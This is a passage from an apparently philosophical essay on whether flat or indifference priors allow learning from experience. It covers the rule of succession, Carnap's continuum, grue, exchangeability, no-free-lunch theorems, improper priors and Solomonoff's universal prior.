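Other repairs change how the reasoner updates. She could discard any prior that gave too low a probability to what she has just observed. Vallinder objects that her opinions might then depend on the order of the evidence, and that she might end up with no priors at all. Which priors she discards would also depend on how the evidence was grouped. With a cut-off of 0.001, she would keep the uniform prior after 20 greens reported one at a time, because it gives each a probability of 1/2, but discard it after a single report of all 20,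 to which it gives a probability of less than one in a million.

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in constraints on the set of priors as a whole rather than on each member. Another approach gives the priors weights that change with the evidence, so the reasoner can come to trust some more than others while the range stays wide. But if those weights are probabilities, the reasoner could use them to average the priors into a single precise one, which is what the critic of precision wanted to avoid.

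The dispute is still open. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, says that the failure to learn "is not an issue for a large class" of such sets. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that where it does occur, it has the further bad effect that someone's opinions can depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after she got the evidence.

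Bradley's claim is plausible, since sets like Walley's do learn from perfect observations. But they learn because someone has limited how strong the priors can be, and that limit isn't based on evidence about emeralds. Vallinder concedes that any view which avoids the problem goes beyond the evidence, and suggests letting people choose how far beyond it to go. By that standard, a small set of inductive priors is a more modest choice than the Laplacean prior alone. The uniform prior is not modest at all, because someone who holds it is certain of the long-run share of greens before seeing any.

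## Equal weight for frequencies or chances instead

A defender of indifference can also accept the principle but deny that sequences are the right things to weigh equally. Someone who knows nothing about a series of emeralds doesn't know how many will be green, so she could give every possible number of green ones the same probability. If she does, she learns from what she sees.

### From equal counts to the rule of succession

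For two emeralds, this gives the Laplacean prior, with 1/3 each on GG and BB and 1/6 each on GB and BG. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green rises to 2/3.

The same method works for longer runs. Suppose the first i emeralds are green, and consider the series up to emerald i + 1. It can have anything from 0 to i + 1 greens, so each count gets 1/(i + 2). The all-green sequence keeps the whole of its share. The sequence with i greens followed by a blue is one of i + 1 sequences with exactly one blue, so it gets only 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

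P(next green | i greens, no blues) = (i + 1)/(i + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky's urn program uses. If g of the n emeralds observed so far are green, the probability that the next one is green is (g + 1)/(n + 2).

The reasoner doesn't need to know how long the series will be. With three emeralds, GGG has probability 1/4 and GGB has 1/12. These add up to 1/3, the same probability that GG has in the prior for two emeralds.

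She is less confident about long runs than about the next emerald. After n greens and no blues, her probability that the next m are all green is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 99 greens, her probability that the next emerald is green is 100/101, but her probability that the next hundred are all green is only 1/2.

### Carnap's continuum

Carnap's preferred measure gives the same prior when there are two colours. In 1952 he made it one member of a family of methods that learn at different speeds. If there are k possible colours, and n_G of the n emeralds seen so far are green, then

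P(next green | data) = (n_G + λ/k)/(n + λ).

The number λ works like a stock of imaginary emeralds, divided equally among the colours, that the reasoner has seen in advance. For n above zero, the prediction is a weighted average of the observed frequency, n_G/n, and the starting value, 1/k:

[n/(n + λ)] × (n_G/n) + [λ/(n + λ)] × (1/k).

Setting λ = k gives (n_G + 1)/(n + k), which is Laplace's rule when there are two colours. As λ grows without limit, the weight of the observed frequency approaches zero and the prediction approaches 1/k after every history. Only the uniform prior predicts 1/k after every history, so it is the limit of the family as λ goes to infinity. At the other extreme, λ = 0, a reasoner who has seen just one emerald, and found it green, is certain that the next will be green.

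| λ (two colours) | Next green after 1 green | After 20 greens | After 1,000 greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.976 | 0.9995 |
| 2 (Laplace) | 0.667 | 0.955 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.524 | 0.75 | 0.990 |
| 2,000 | 0.5002 | 0.505 | 0.667 |
| No limit (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Carnap tried different values of λ on various examples and concluded that it should not be much below 1 or much above 2. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, argues for exactly 2. If green and blue start at 1/2 each, he finds it natural to spread belief evenly over the unknown chance of green, and this gives the rule of succession, which requires λ = 2. His argument for that value therefore relies on indifference over chances.

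With more than two colours, the reasoner has to decide how to count them. Suppose emeralds can be green, blue or red. Equal weight on every combination of counts gives green a probability of 1/3 at first and 1/2 after one green emerald. If she sorts the same emeralds into "green" and "not green", she starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3. In his late work, Carnap proposed using geometry to set the starting probabilities. Maher illustrates this with a cube whose three axes measure the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. If the shades we call red fill a twentieth of the cube, red starts at 1/20, and splitting blue into light and dark doesn't change that. But other ways of mapping the colours give different shares. Maher replies that any natural map will probably agree well enough with our rough sense of the probabilities, and that we should choose another if it doesn't. This reply relies on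 our sense of the probabilities to choose the map, so it cannot help someone who has no such sense.

### The cube factory and grue

The trouble with colours is an instance of the best-known objection to the principle of indifference, that it gives different answers when we divide the possibilities differently. *Simplicity and indifference* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. Equal weight on lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm. But the volumes range from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1, so equal weight on volumes gives 1/8. The reasoner is equally ignorant of the length and the volume, but she can't be indifferent about both.

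Giving equal weight to sequences conflicts in the same way with giving equal weight to counts of greens. Even if counts are the more natural choice, a defender of counts still has to say what to count. Suppose there are two emeralds. An emerald is grue if it is green and observed first or blue and observed second, and bleen if it is blue and observed first or green and observed second. In GB both emeralds are grue, in BG both are bleen, and GG and BB have one of each. The table shows the result of giving equal weight to the three possible frequencies of grue, as Neth does to raise the problem.

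| | Equal weight on sequences | On frequencies of green | On frequencies of grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| GB | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BG | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second green, after a first green | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the grue prior, a first green emerald lowers the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 1/3. The reasoner still learns from experience, because a first grue emerald raises the probability that the second is grue to 2/3. In a series of 100, where "grue" means green for the first 99 and blue for the hundredth, after seeing 99 green emeralds she gives a probability of 100/101 to the last being blue.

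"Grue" isn't shown to be an artificial word by the mention of the order of observation in its definition, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed early and bleen if observed later. Past success doesn't favor "green" either, since predictions of green and predictions of grue have been right equally often until the hundredth emerald.

The sceptic can use this to argue for the uniform prior. Suppose a reasoner can't decide between counting greens and counting grues, so she averages the two priors. With two emeralds, each colour sequence gets 1/3 from one prior and 1/6 from the other, which averages to 1/4, the same as under the uniform prior. The same happens with longer series if she averages over every way of swapping the words "green" and "blue" at chosen positions. A reasoner who is indifferent between vocabularies therefore ends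 up giving every sequence equal weight, so the defender of counts needs a reason to prefer one vocabulary.

### When order makes no difference

A prior is exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in their order. The Laplacean prior is exchangeable, and most grue-like priors are not. With three emeralds, let "grue" mean green if first and blue if later. Equal weight on the four possible frequencies of grue gives 1/4 to GBB, where every emerald is grue, and 1/12 to BBG, although each sequence has one green and two blues. With two emeralds, the grue prior is exchangeable, since GB and BG are equally probable. Neth points out that this prior would suit someone who is drawing from an urn of two emeralds and is two-thirds sure that it holds one of each colour.

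A reasoner who insists that order makes no difference therefore has grounds to reject the grue prior for three or more emeralds. But she could also have described the series in terms of grue and bleen and insisted that their order makes no difference. That would exclude the Laplacean prior, which gives 1/4 to GGG and 1/12 to BGB, although each has one grue emerald and two bleen ones. Only some priors, including the uniform prior, pass both tests.

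Neth suggests a reason for favouring green. If we are picking emeralds at random, their colours don't depend on when we look at them, so a prior that gives probability 1 to a green emerald first and a blue one second is wrong for the situation. This is a good reason for anyone who knows how the emeralds are picked, but the ignorant reasoner doesn't know this. Neth accepts that on a subjectivist view nothing objective favours either kind of exchangeability.

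Exchangeability also permits very different priors. The dogmatist who is certain that every emerald is green has an exchangeable prior. Requiring every sequence to have nonzero probability excludes him but not the uniform prior. Some exchangeable priors even make green less likely after green emeralds are observed. Earman and Salmon give an example in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* that assigns 1/20 each to GGG and BBB and 3/20 to each of the six mixed sequences. The probability of green is 1/2 for the first emerald, but it falls to 2/5 for the second after one green and to 1/4 for the third after two.

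Such a prior works only for a finite series. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any exchangeable prior over an endless series matches the opinions of someone who thinks each emerald independently has the same chance θ of being green, but who may be unsure of θ. The probability of two greens minus the square of the probability of one is then the variance of θ, which can't be negative. So a first green emerald never makes a second less probable, and it makes a second more probable unless the reasoner is certain of θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that symmetry alone gave Carnap only the first of these results, so he needed further assumptions to guarantee learning.

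This result greatly weakens the cube-factory objection when it is applied to chances. Suppose someone spreads belief evenly over θ², the chance that two given emeralds are both green, instead of over θ. Her probability that the first emerald is green is 2/3 instead of 1/2, and after one green it rises to 3/4 instead of 2/3. The numbers depend on which quantity she chose, but she learns either way. To learn, she needs only to treat order as irrelevant and have some doubt about the chance. The sceptic can still ask why an ignorant person should treat the order of greens and blues as irrelevant, or why she should have doubts of that kind.

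Ignoring order also has a disadvantage, because a reasoner with an exchangeable prior cannot learn to continue an alternating pattern. After a hundred emeralds that alternate green, blue, green, blue, the Laplacean prior gives the next one a probability of 51/102, or 1/2, of being green, as it would if the same colours had come in a jumble. Whatever the reasoner has seen, an exchangeable prior requires her to think that the next two emeralds are as likely to be blue then green as green then blue, so neither order can have a probability above 1/2. Someone who had noticed the pattern would be nearly certain that the next two would be green then blue.

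A reasoner could detect the alternation by giving equal weight to each possible number of colour changes. A hundred emeralds can have from 0 to 99 changes, so she gives probability 1/100 to a change at every step and loses only about 7.6 bits on the alternating series, while the Laplacean prior loses about 103. Her next prediction gives another change a probability of 100/101. She does just as well on a hundred greens. But if the emeralds come in pairs, GGBBGGBB, the colour changes at about half the steps, so her predictions stay close to 1/2. Neth mentions that mathematicians have generalised exchangeability to capture some patterns of this kind. Each generalisation again requires someone to decide which features of a sequence matter.

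### Equal weight at the level that explains the rest

Huemer proposes a rule for that decision. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, he says we should give equal probabilities to the alternatives at the most basic level of explanation, then work out the probabilities of everything that depends on them.

His main illustration is a lamp. Someone drew a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue or green marbles, then made sure the lamp was on if the marble was red and off if it was not. Equal weight on the lamp's two states gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while equal weight on the three colours gives 1/3. Almost everyone prefers 1/3, and Huemer's rule explains why. The draw determined the state of the lamp, so we should give equal weight to the colours.

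One thing can be more basic than another without causing it. Huemer imagines an artificial brain in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Whether the brain is in pain depends on its physical state, so we should give equal weight to the physical states. The probability of pain is then 100,000 in 4 million, or 0.025, not the 1/3 we would get by giving equal weight to pain, pleasure and neither.

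The rule also answers puzzles like the cube factory, but the answer depends on how the factory works. Lengths get equal weight if a machine cuts each cube to a chosen length, and volumes do if it measures out a volume of metal and presses that into a cube. Huemer's own case is a 100-mile drive that took between one and two hours. He puts equal weight on speeds, because the speed determined how long the drive took, and gets a probability of 2/3 that it took at most an hour and a half. But a driver who had to arrive at a certain time might have chosen her speed to suit it. A reasoner who doesn't know whether the speed explains the duration or the reverse can't apply the rule, and Huemer allows that some probabilities may then be indeterminate.

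For emeralds, Huemer takes the unknown chance of green to be more basic than the colours, because the chance helps to explain them. Spreading belief evenly over that chance leads to the rule of succession, as it did for Yudkowsky's urn with an unknown chance of red. Giving equal weight to each possible number of greens gave the same predictions, but Huemer now has a reason to choose this prior over the uniform prior.

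The reason depends on what chances and laws are. Huemer thinks laws govern events. The Humean view, defended by the philosopher David Lewis, is that laws only summarise patterns in what happens. Individual emeralds are then more basic than any law about them, and Huemer accepts that his rule would put equal weight on sequences and lead to the uniform prior. He counts this against the Humean view because he thinks those priors are wrong. A sceptic who doesn't object to the priors won't count it against the view.

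Suppose that laws do govern. Huemer says the laws and standing background conditions are more basic than the chance of an outcome, because the chance depends on them. For example, the chance of green might be the square of some feature of the rock that ranges from 0 to 1. Equal weight over the values of that feature gives the first emerald a probability of 1/3 of being green, and the second a probability of 3/5 if the first is green. Huemer advises using the most basic level we know of and reassigning our probabilities if we discover a deeper one. He admits that this reassignment isn't conditioning. It would change how fast the reasoner learns, but she will still learn as long as the feature is the same for every emerald and she is unsure of its value.

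Laws without exceptions cause another difficulty. An exact chance of 1 is a single point in a continuous range, so equal weight on chances gives it a probability of zero, and no number of greens can raise that. Huemer thinks scientists would reasonably come to believe in such a law after enough varied instances. He therefore tries giving 1/4 to "green is necessary", 1/4 to "green is impossible" and the remaining 1/2 evenly to the chances in between. After i greens and no blues, the probability that green is necessary is (i + 1)/(i + 3), which is 98 per cent after 97 greens. But after a single green emerald, the probability that the next is green is 5/6, which he calls "scarcely believable". He suggests adding further alternatives to slow the learning down, such as the possibility that no law applies. His judgement about how fast we ought to learn then helps to select the alternatives, much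 as Carnap's judgement selected λ.

The derivation also assumes that every emerald has the same chance of being green. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson argues against Huemer that the principle of indifference, if anything, supports the sceptic.

### Indifference and deference to chances

Huemer's calculation also relies on the Principal Principle, since he sets his probability for green, given each supposed chance, equal to that chance. Gallow proves in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* that a reasoner can't follow this principle if she is also indifferent between all the possibilities she recognises.

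A full description of a possibility specifies both what happens and what the chances are. Suppose there is one emerald, and one hypothesis gives it a 0.6 chance of being green. If chances are something in addition to what happens, the emerald could be blue even though this hypothesis is true. Deferring to the chances makes "green, with a chance of 0.6" one and a half times as probable as "blue, with a chance of 0.6", but full indifference makes them equally probable. The same conflict arises in Pettigrew's urn example, where equal weight on eight possibilities stopped the reasoner from learning which urn she had.

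Using a set of priors instead of a single prior doesn't remove the problem. An ignorant reasoner might want her probability for each full possibility, such as "green, with a chance of 0.6", to range from 0 to 1. But if every prior in the set defers to the chances, none can give that possibility more than 0.6, because even a prior certain that the chance is 0.6 would give it only 0.6.

Huemer can avoid this problem by being indifferent only between chances, but he then has to defend a weaker principle than "treat all possibilities alike". Gallow considers two ways to weaken the stronger one. One gives equal weight to every description of what happens, leaving out the chances. For emeralds, this is the uniform prior over sequences.

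The other principle gives equal probability only to claims that are equally well supported, and it allows support to come from reasons we have before any observation. Huemer's rule fits this principle, since being more basic could be such a reason. But the principle gives little guidance until someone lists those reasons. Gallow observes that if they alone settled the probability of every possibility, indifference would be redundant. Williamson's and Pettigrew's arguments about avoiding the worst case don't support this weaker principle either, because deferring to a chance of 0.6 exposes the reasoner to a larger loss if the emerald turns out to be blue.

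Gallow doesn't know of any argument that we may trust chances before we have evidence but may not trust regularities, testimony or our senses. This counts against a sceptic who defers to chances and still insists on equal weight for sequences. She already accepts that some claims can support others before any observation, so she can't deny that a run of green supports more green merely because no observation shows that it does.

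### Choosing the properties

Huemer sets grue aside at the start by considering only arguments that use ordinary predicates, but his rule might handle it. An emerald has its colour before anyone observes it, so it seems to be grue because of its colour and its place in the order, not the other way round. However, this assumes that some properties are more basic than others, whatever words people use for them.

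Carnap restricted the basic properties to those of a single kind, such as colour or shape. Grue combines colour with time, so it doesn't qualify. Carnap admitted that his notion of a kind needed more clarification, but Maher thinks his examples are clear enough for readers "of good will". Darren Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, objects that Carnap's choice depends too much on human senses. He imagines two foetuses who discuss by telepathy, before they have any experiences, what their priors should be. They agree until one acquires an infrared receptor. On Carnap's approach, her priors should change, and Bradley asks why a change to her eyes should affect what she expects the world to be like.

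Bradley proposes favouring hypotheses stated in terms of natural properties, the most fundamental ones, on which everything else depends. The best candidates are the properties of fundamental physics. "All emeralds are green" then gets a higher prior than "all emeralds are grue" because green is more natural. He holds that a reasoner can tell which properties are natural in a possible world without knowing whether that world is the actual one. She uses evidence to rule out possible worlds, not to learn which properties are natural in them.

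The proposal would break the tie between green and grue without relying on anyone's vocabulary. But it requires a lot of an ignorant reasoner, who has to recognise the fundamental properties of every world she considers. Bradley also treats constraints on priors as basic posits, justified by what they achieve. Here they are meant to support induction, so a sceptic who doubts induction has no reason to accept them. For indifference itself, Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, claims only that its principles can hold in some cases, even though Carnap's search for a universal set is widely thought to have failed.

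Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, tries to do without natural properties by using only which experiences a reasoner can tell apart. Her first experience gets the number 0. Each later one gets the number of an earlier experience if she can't distinguish the two, and otherwise the next unused number. Twenty green emeralds followed by more green emeralds produce a row of 0s, while twenty green emeralds followed by blue emeralds produce twenty 0s and then 1s. The rows are the same whether she calls the emeralds green, grue or anything else. Avni then gives higher priors to simpler rows. An alternating series becomes 0101, which is also simple, so a reasoner with such a prior could learn to continue it.

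This suits an agent that has only its sense inputs to go on, but the numbering alone doesn't produce learning. If there are only two colours and the agent gives equal weight to every possible row of a given length, it again predicts each colour with probability 1/2. Only the preference for simple rows changes these predictions. Avni grants that measuring simplicity is arguably an unsolved problem, and claims only that his method would make better use of a solution than Bradley's would. The LessWrong post *notes on occam via solomonoff vs hierarchical bayes* tries to derive the preference for simplicity from indifference, by giving equal weight to computer programs instead of to the sequences they produce.

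## Flat priors over infinite and unstructured sets of hypotheses

Equal weight on computer programs and equal weight on sequences lead to very different predictions, so flatness alone doesn't stop a reasoner from learning. A reasoner with a flat prior over a short list of hypotheses can learn very quickly. It fails to learn when the list is so long, or the hypotheses have so little structure, that the prior supports every continuation of the observations equally.

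### The cost of a long list

Suppose a reasoner gives equal weight to K hypotheses, each of which predicts a different series of emeralds with certainty, and one of them is true. She then gives the true series probability 1/K. Her losses on the separate emeralds add up to her loss on the whole series, so she loses log2 K bits in total. Sterkenburg proves more generally that, on any sequence, a weighted average of predictors loses at most −log2 w bits more than a predictor to which it gives weight w.

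For example, she may be sure that the colours repeat in blocks of ten without knowing which block it is. There are 1,024 possible blocks, and she loses 1 bit on each of the first ten emeralds. After that she predicts every emerald with certainty, so her total loss stays at 10 bits even if the series runs to a million. If she instead gives equal weight to every sequence of N colours, K is 2^N and she loses N bits. She identifies the true sequence only when she sees the last emerald, which is too late to use it for any prediction.

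What she can learn depends on which hypotheses are on the list as well as how many there are. Suppose she is sure that the first 90 of 100 emeralds are green, and gives equal weight to the 1,024 ways of colouring the last ten. She loses 10 bits in total, as before, but seeing one emerald never changes her prediction for another. With repeating blocks, every hypothesis gives the third, thirteenth and twenty-third emeralds the same colour, so seeing one of them tells her the colour of the others.

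A short list is also risky. If the true sequence isn't on it, she will eventually see a colour she gave probability 0, and her loss will be infinite. She can avoid that by listing every sequence, but then she learns nothing.

### Eight kinds of emerald

The same difficulty arises when someone tries to learn a function, meaning a rule that assigns an output to each input. Suppose every emerald is large or small, clear or cloudy, and from the north or south of the mine. These features make eight kinds of emerald. Suppose also that emeralds of the same kind are either all green or all not green. There are then 2^8, or 256, functions from kinds to colours. Once the reasoner has seen emeralds of seven kinds, only two functions fit, and they disagree about the eighth. If she began with equal weight on all 256, she gives the eighth kind a 1/2 probability of being green, even if the other seven were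 all green.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that the same happens with any number of inputs. If there are k possible outputs, each has probability 1/k for an input the learner hasn't seen, as each colour did for the next emerald.

When she meets a second large, clear emerald from the north, she remembers the first and predicts the colour with certainty, so she never loses more than 8 bits in total. But with thirty features there would be over a billion descriptions, and if they were all about equally common, she would hardly ever see the same one twice.

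Shortening the list of functions gives her predictions for new inputs, but the predictions depend on how she shortens it. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it takes every number to itself, including 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and it takes 0 to 9. The first function belongs to a family of 361 straight lines, and the second to a family of 361 cubics that share their two leading terms. The families also predict the observations equally well. With a flat prior over either one, two observations single out a function that predicts the third correctly. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the cubic family to fit the observations, but they ask what makes it look more contrived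 than the lines, apart from our existing preference for lines.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set, the examples they learn from. He proved that for any two algorithms, in a certain sense "as many" target functions favour the first as favour the second. The result became known as a no-free-lunch theorem. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea back through papers from 1994 and 1980 to Hume.

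The proof is short for eight kinds of emerald, each with one of two possible colours. An algorithm sees the colours of seven kinds and guesses the colour of the eighth. There are 128 ways to colour the seven kinds, and each fits two functions, one for which the guess is right and one for which it is wrong. Every algorithm therefore guesses correctly for exactly 128 of the 256 functions, whether it picks the most common colour, picks the rarest or always answers blue, so its average error over all the functions is 1/2. Someone with a flat prior over the functions would expect this same error, which is why Neth calls the uniform prior's failure to learn the key idea behind the theorem.

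The algorithms perform equally only if each guess is scored as right or wrong. Under log loss, an algorithm that gives each colour a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit on the eighth kind. One that gives the colour it predicts a probability of 0.9 loses an average of 1.74 bits over the two surviving functions. So if we average over all targets, log loss is lower for the algorithm that does not generalise.

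Wolpert's most striking example concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. A scientist holds back some of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back data. In "anti-cross-validation", she keeps the one that predicts it worst. Suppose one algorithm always predicts the most common colour and the other the rarest, and all seven kinds of emerald so far are green. Cross-validation selects the first algorithm, which predicts green for the eighth kind, and anti-cross-validation selects the second, which predicts blue. Each prediction is right for one of the two functions that fit the data, and the two methods do equally well on average over all the functions.

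### What the theorem says about real learning

*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) criticizes researchers for often using the theorem to support the wrong claim, that no one model can be best at everything. According to the paper, the theorem shows roughly that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he uses the uniform distribution over problems only as a tool and never advocated it. He is answering a common objection, that real problems don't come from a uniform distribution. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets, so anyone who recommends an algorithm has to argue for a distribution that suits it. Showing that the distribution is uneven isn't enough, because an uneven distribution could just as well suit anti-cross-validation.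 Wolpert also proves a version of the theorem for distributions, in which an algorithm that does better than another over some set of distributions does correspondingly worse over the rest.

According to *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), in the worst case for a textbook version of the theorem, all inputs are equally common and an algorithm would need to see at least half of them. Critics also object that real inputs are rarely spread so evenly. If nine emeralds in ten are large, clear and from the north, someone who remembers the colour of that one kind will be right at least nine times in ten. *Overfitting has a limitation* states that the original theorem fails when the inputs are concentrated enough, but proves a modified version for uneven distributions. In any case, uneven inputs help only with kinds of emerald that the learner has already seen.

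Statistical learning theory proves that some algorithms will probably do about as well on new data as on their training data. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these guarantees are relative to a restricted class of functions, which someone has to supply, so they don't avoid the problem. In the example with 19 numbers, the lines and the cubics both form small classes, and the theory doesn't determine which one contains a good approximation to the true function. Wolpert also notes that many of these proofs fix the target and average over the data it might produce, whereas a learner has to infer the target from the data it has.

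The assumptions can't all come from experience either. Suppose a reasoner starts with equal weight on every sequence of 100 colour functions, one for each mine, and then learns the first 99. Each of the 256 possible functions still has a probability of 1/256 at the hundredth mine. Ebtekar and colleagues extend this argument to evolution. They imagine creatures that each compute some function and survive only if they answer correctly. If the first generation contains every function equally often, natural selection works like conditioning a flat prior on the correct answers, and the survivors do no better than chance on the first new question.

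So a neural network that generalises well must have had a bias before it saw any data. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function from bits to a single bit it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often than others. If the same holds for the emerald functions, "always green" starts with more weight than a function with no pattern. This bias could help explain why such networks generalise, provided that the same functions tend to fit real data.

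*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns against treating this bias as a general principle of method. It calls the bias "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good", and includes in that assumption the choice of language for measuring simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks succeed because they share a low-complexity structure with real data. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why. An appeal to past success doesn't answer that question, because it assumes that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones, as with the hundredth mine.

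### No uniform prior over the whole numbers

When there are infinitely many hypotheses, a flat prior may not exist. Suppose an endless series of emeralds contains at least one blue one, and let N be the position of the first. An ignorant reasoner cannot give every value of N the same probability, c, because the probabilities should add up to 1. If c is above zero, the probabilities of any more than 1/c values add up to more than 1. If c is zero, the probabilities of all the values add up to zero.

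The case where c is zero relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of rival possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Under this rule, every prior over an endless list of hypotheses must favour some over others. At most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1 per cent or more, and only finitely many can reach any given positive probability, however small. But we can choose which hypotheses to favour, and the probabilities can rise for the first billion values of N before they start to fall.

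The uniform prior over sequences doesn't break the rule. There are too many endless sequences to list, so each can have probability zero even though together they have probability 1. But the uniform prior is far from flat over N, since it gives probability 2^−n to the first blue emerald being the nth. The Laplacean prior gives that 1/(n(n + 1)). Both favour an early blue, but the Laplacean probabilities fall much more slowly, so under the Laplacean prior a long run of greens raises the probability of another green.

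| Prior for the position N of the first blue | N = 1 | N above 10 | Next green, after 10 greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−n (uniform over sequences) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1/(n(n + 1)) (Laplacean) | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.917 |
| Flat from 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Flat from 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.99999 | 0.999999 |

A reasoner could make her prior flat up to some limit, as in the last two rows. But the limit is arbitrary, and such a prior makes her almost certain that the first emerald will be green. The higher the limit, the more certain she is.

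### Dropping countable additivity

She could keep a flat prior with no limit on N by requiring additivity only for finite lists. Every value of N can then have probability zero while the whole list has probability 1. But for any number we name, she will be certain that the first blue emerald comes later, though she is also certain that it comes eventually. When it appears, she will have seen something to which she gave probability zero, so she can't use the usual formula for conditioning.

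She can also lose money for certain. Because she gives each value of N a probability of zero, she will give away a ticket that pays 1 if N is 1, another that pays 1 if N is 2, and so on for every value of N. Exactly one ticket will win. The certain loss requires infinitely many tickets, so she can reply that nobody could collect them all.

The flat prior causes a stranger problem when there is a second mine. Let M be the position of that mine's first blue emerald, and suppose she has the same flat prior for M and treats the mines as unrelated. If she learns that M is 7, she will be certain that N is larger, because she gives zero probability to N being 7 or less. The same is true for any other value of M, and if she learns N first, she will be certain that M is larger. She therefore knows in advance that which mine she visits first will determine which number she becomes certain is larger.

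Norton argues in *Why Not Bayes* that we shouldn't try to repair probability theory for such cases. He thinks an infinite lottery that treats every whole number alike requires a different logic of induction. He also distrusts conclusions that people draw from flat priors over infinite sets. For example, Peter van Inwagen argued that there is only one possible world with nothing in it and infinitely many with something, so the probability that there is nothing is zero. Norton calls this a fallacy, because premises with so little content can't support such a strong conclusion. The same objection applies to being certain, before seeing any emeralds, that the first trillion will all be green.

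### Priors that don't add up to 1

An improper prior gives every hypothesis a weight, but the weights add up to infinity. *Improper Priors* (2016) explains how to use one. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of her observations under that hypothesis. Once the total is finite, she rescales the weights to add up to 1.

If she gives every value of N a weight of 1, she has no probability for the next emerald's color even after a million greens, because infinitely many values remain, each still with a weight of 1. The total weight becomes finite only when she sees the first blue emerald, and by then she knows N.

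*Improper Priors* gives an example in which the total weight starts out infinite and becomes finite after two measurements. The measurements come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation σ, and every positive σ starts with equal weight. After a first measurement of 6, the weights are proportional to (1/σ)e^(−18/σ²). Their total is still infinite, because for large σ they shrink only as fast as 1/σ. After a second measurement of 42, the weights are proportional to (1/σ²)e^(−900/σ²), and their total is finite. The reasoner can now rescale them into probabilities, and σ has about an even chance of being above 63.

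These results depend on the scale, as in the cube factory. If she gives equal weight to each value of the logarithm of σ, the total is finite after one measurement. With some other improper priors, the total stays infinite however much data she collects. Suppose x is an unknown mean and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. Weights of e^(x⁴) then always have an infinite total, because each measurement multiplies them by a factor that shrinks only about as fast as e^(−x²/2). *Improper Priors* gives weights of e^(x²) as an example, but three of these measurements are enough to make their total finite.

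### A flat prior on an unknown mean

Suppose the weights of emeralds from one mine follow a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1 carat. The reasoner starts with an improper prior that is flat over every value of μ. After one emerald of x carats, her weights are proportional to e^(−(μ − x)²/2). Their total is finite, so she can already make predictions. After n emeralds with an average of x̄ carats, multiplying the factors together gives weights proportional to

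e^(−n(μ − x̄)²/2).

Her posterior for μ is a bell curve centred on the sample average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. After 100 emeralds that average 5 carats, she is about 95 per cent sure that μ is between 4.8 and 5.2, and she expects the next emerald to weigh about 5 carats. *Improper Priors* notes that the usual non-Bayesian estimate is also centred on the sample average.

She learns because all the emeralds have the same mean. If she instead gave each emerald its own mean and spread her probability evenly over every possible list of means, weighing one emerald would give her information about its mean but none about the next emerald. Both priors are flat, but only the first lets her learn about one emerald from another.

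### Random programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964. It spreads its weight evenly over the inputs to a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run. Suppose this computer runs an endless string of random bits as its program, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The universal prior gives each sequence the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence.

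If a program of L bits prints some sequence, the random string begins with that program with probability 2^−L. The sequence therefore has at least that probability, and any other programs that print it add more. So a reasoner with this prior loses at most L bits on the sequence, the same as she would lose with a flat prior over 2^L hypotheses.

Uniform input can produce an inductive prior even on a very simple machine. Suppose that if the first input bit is 0, the machine copies the rest of its input to the output, and if the first bit is 1, it prints the second bit over and over. Let 0 stand for green in the output. The machine prints n greens in a row with probability 1/4 + 2^−(n+1), where the 1/4 comes from inputs that begin with 1 and then 0. After ten greens, the probability of another is about 0.999. Induction with this machine works only for an unbroken run of one colour, but a universal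 computer can print any pattern that a program can generate.

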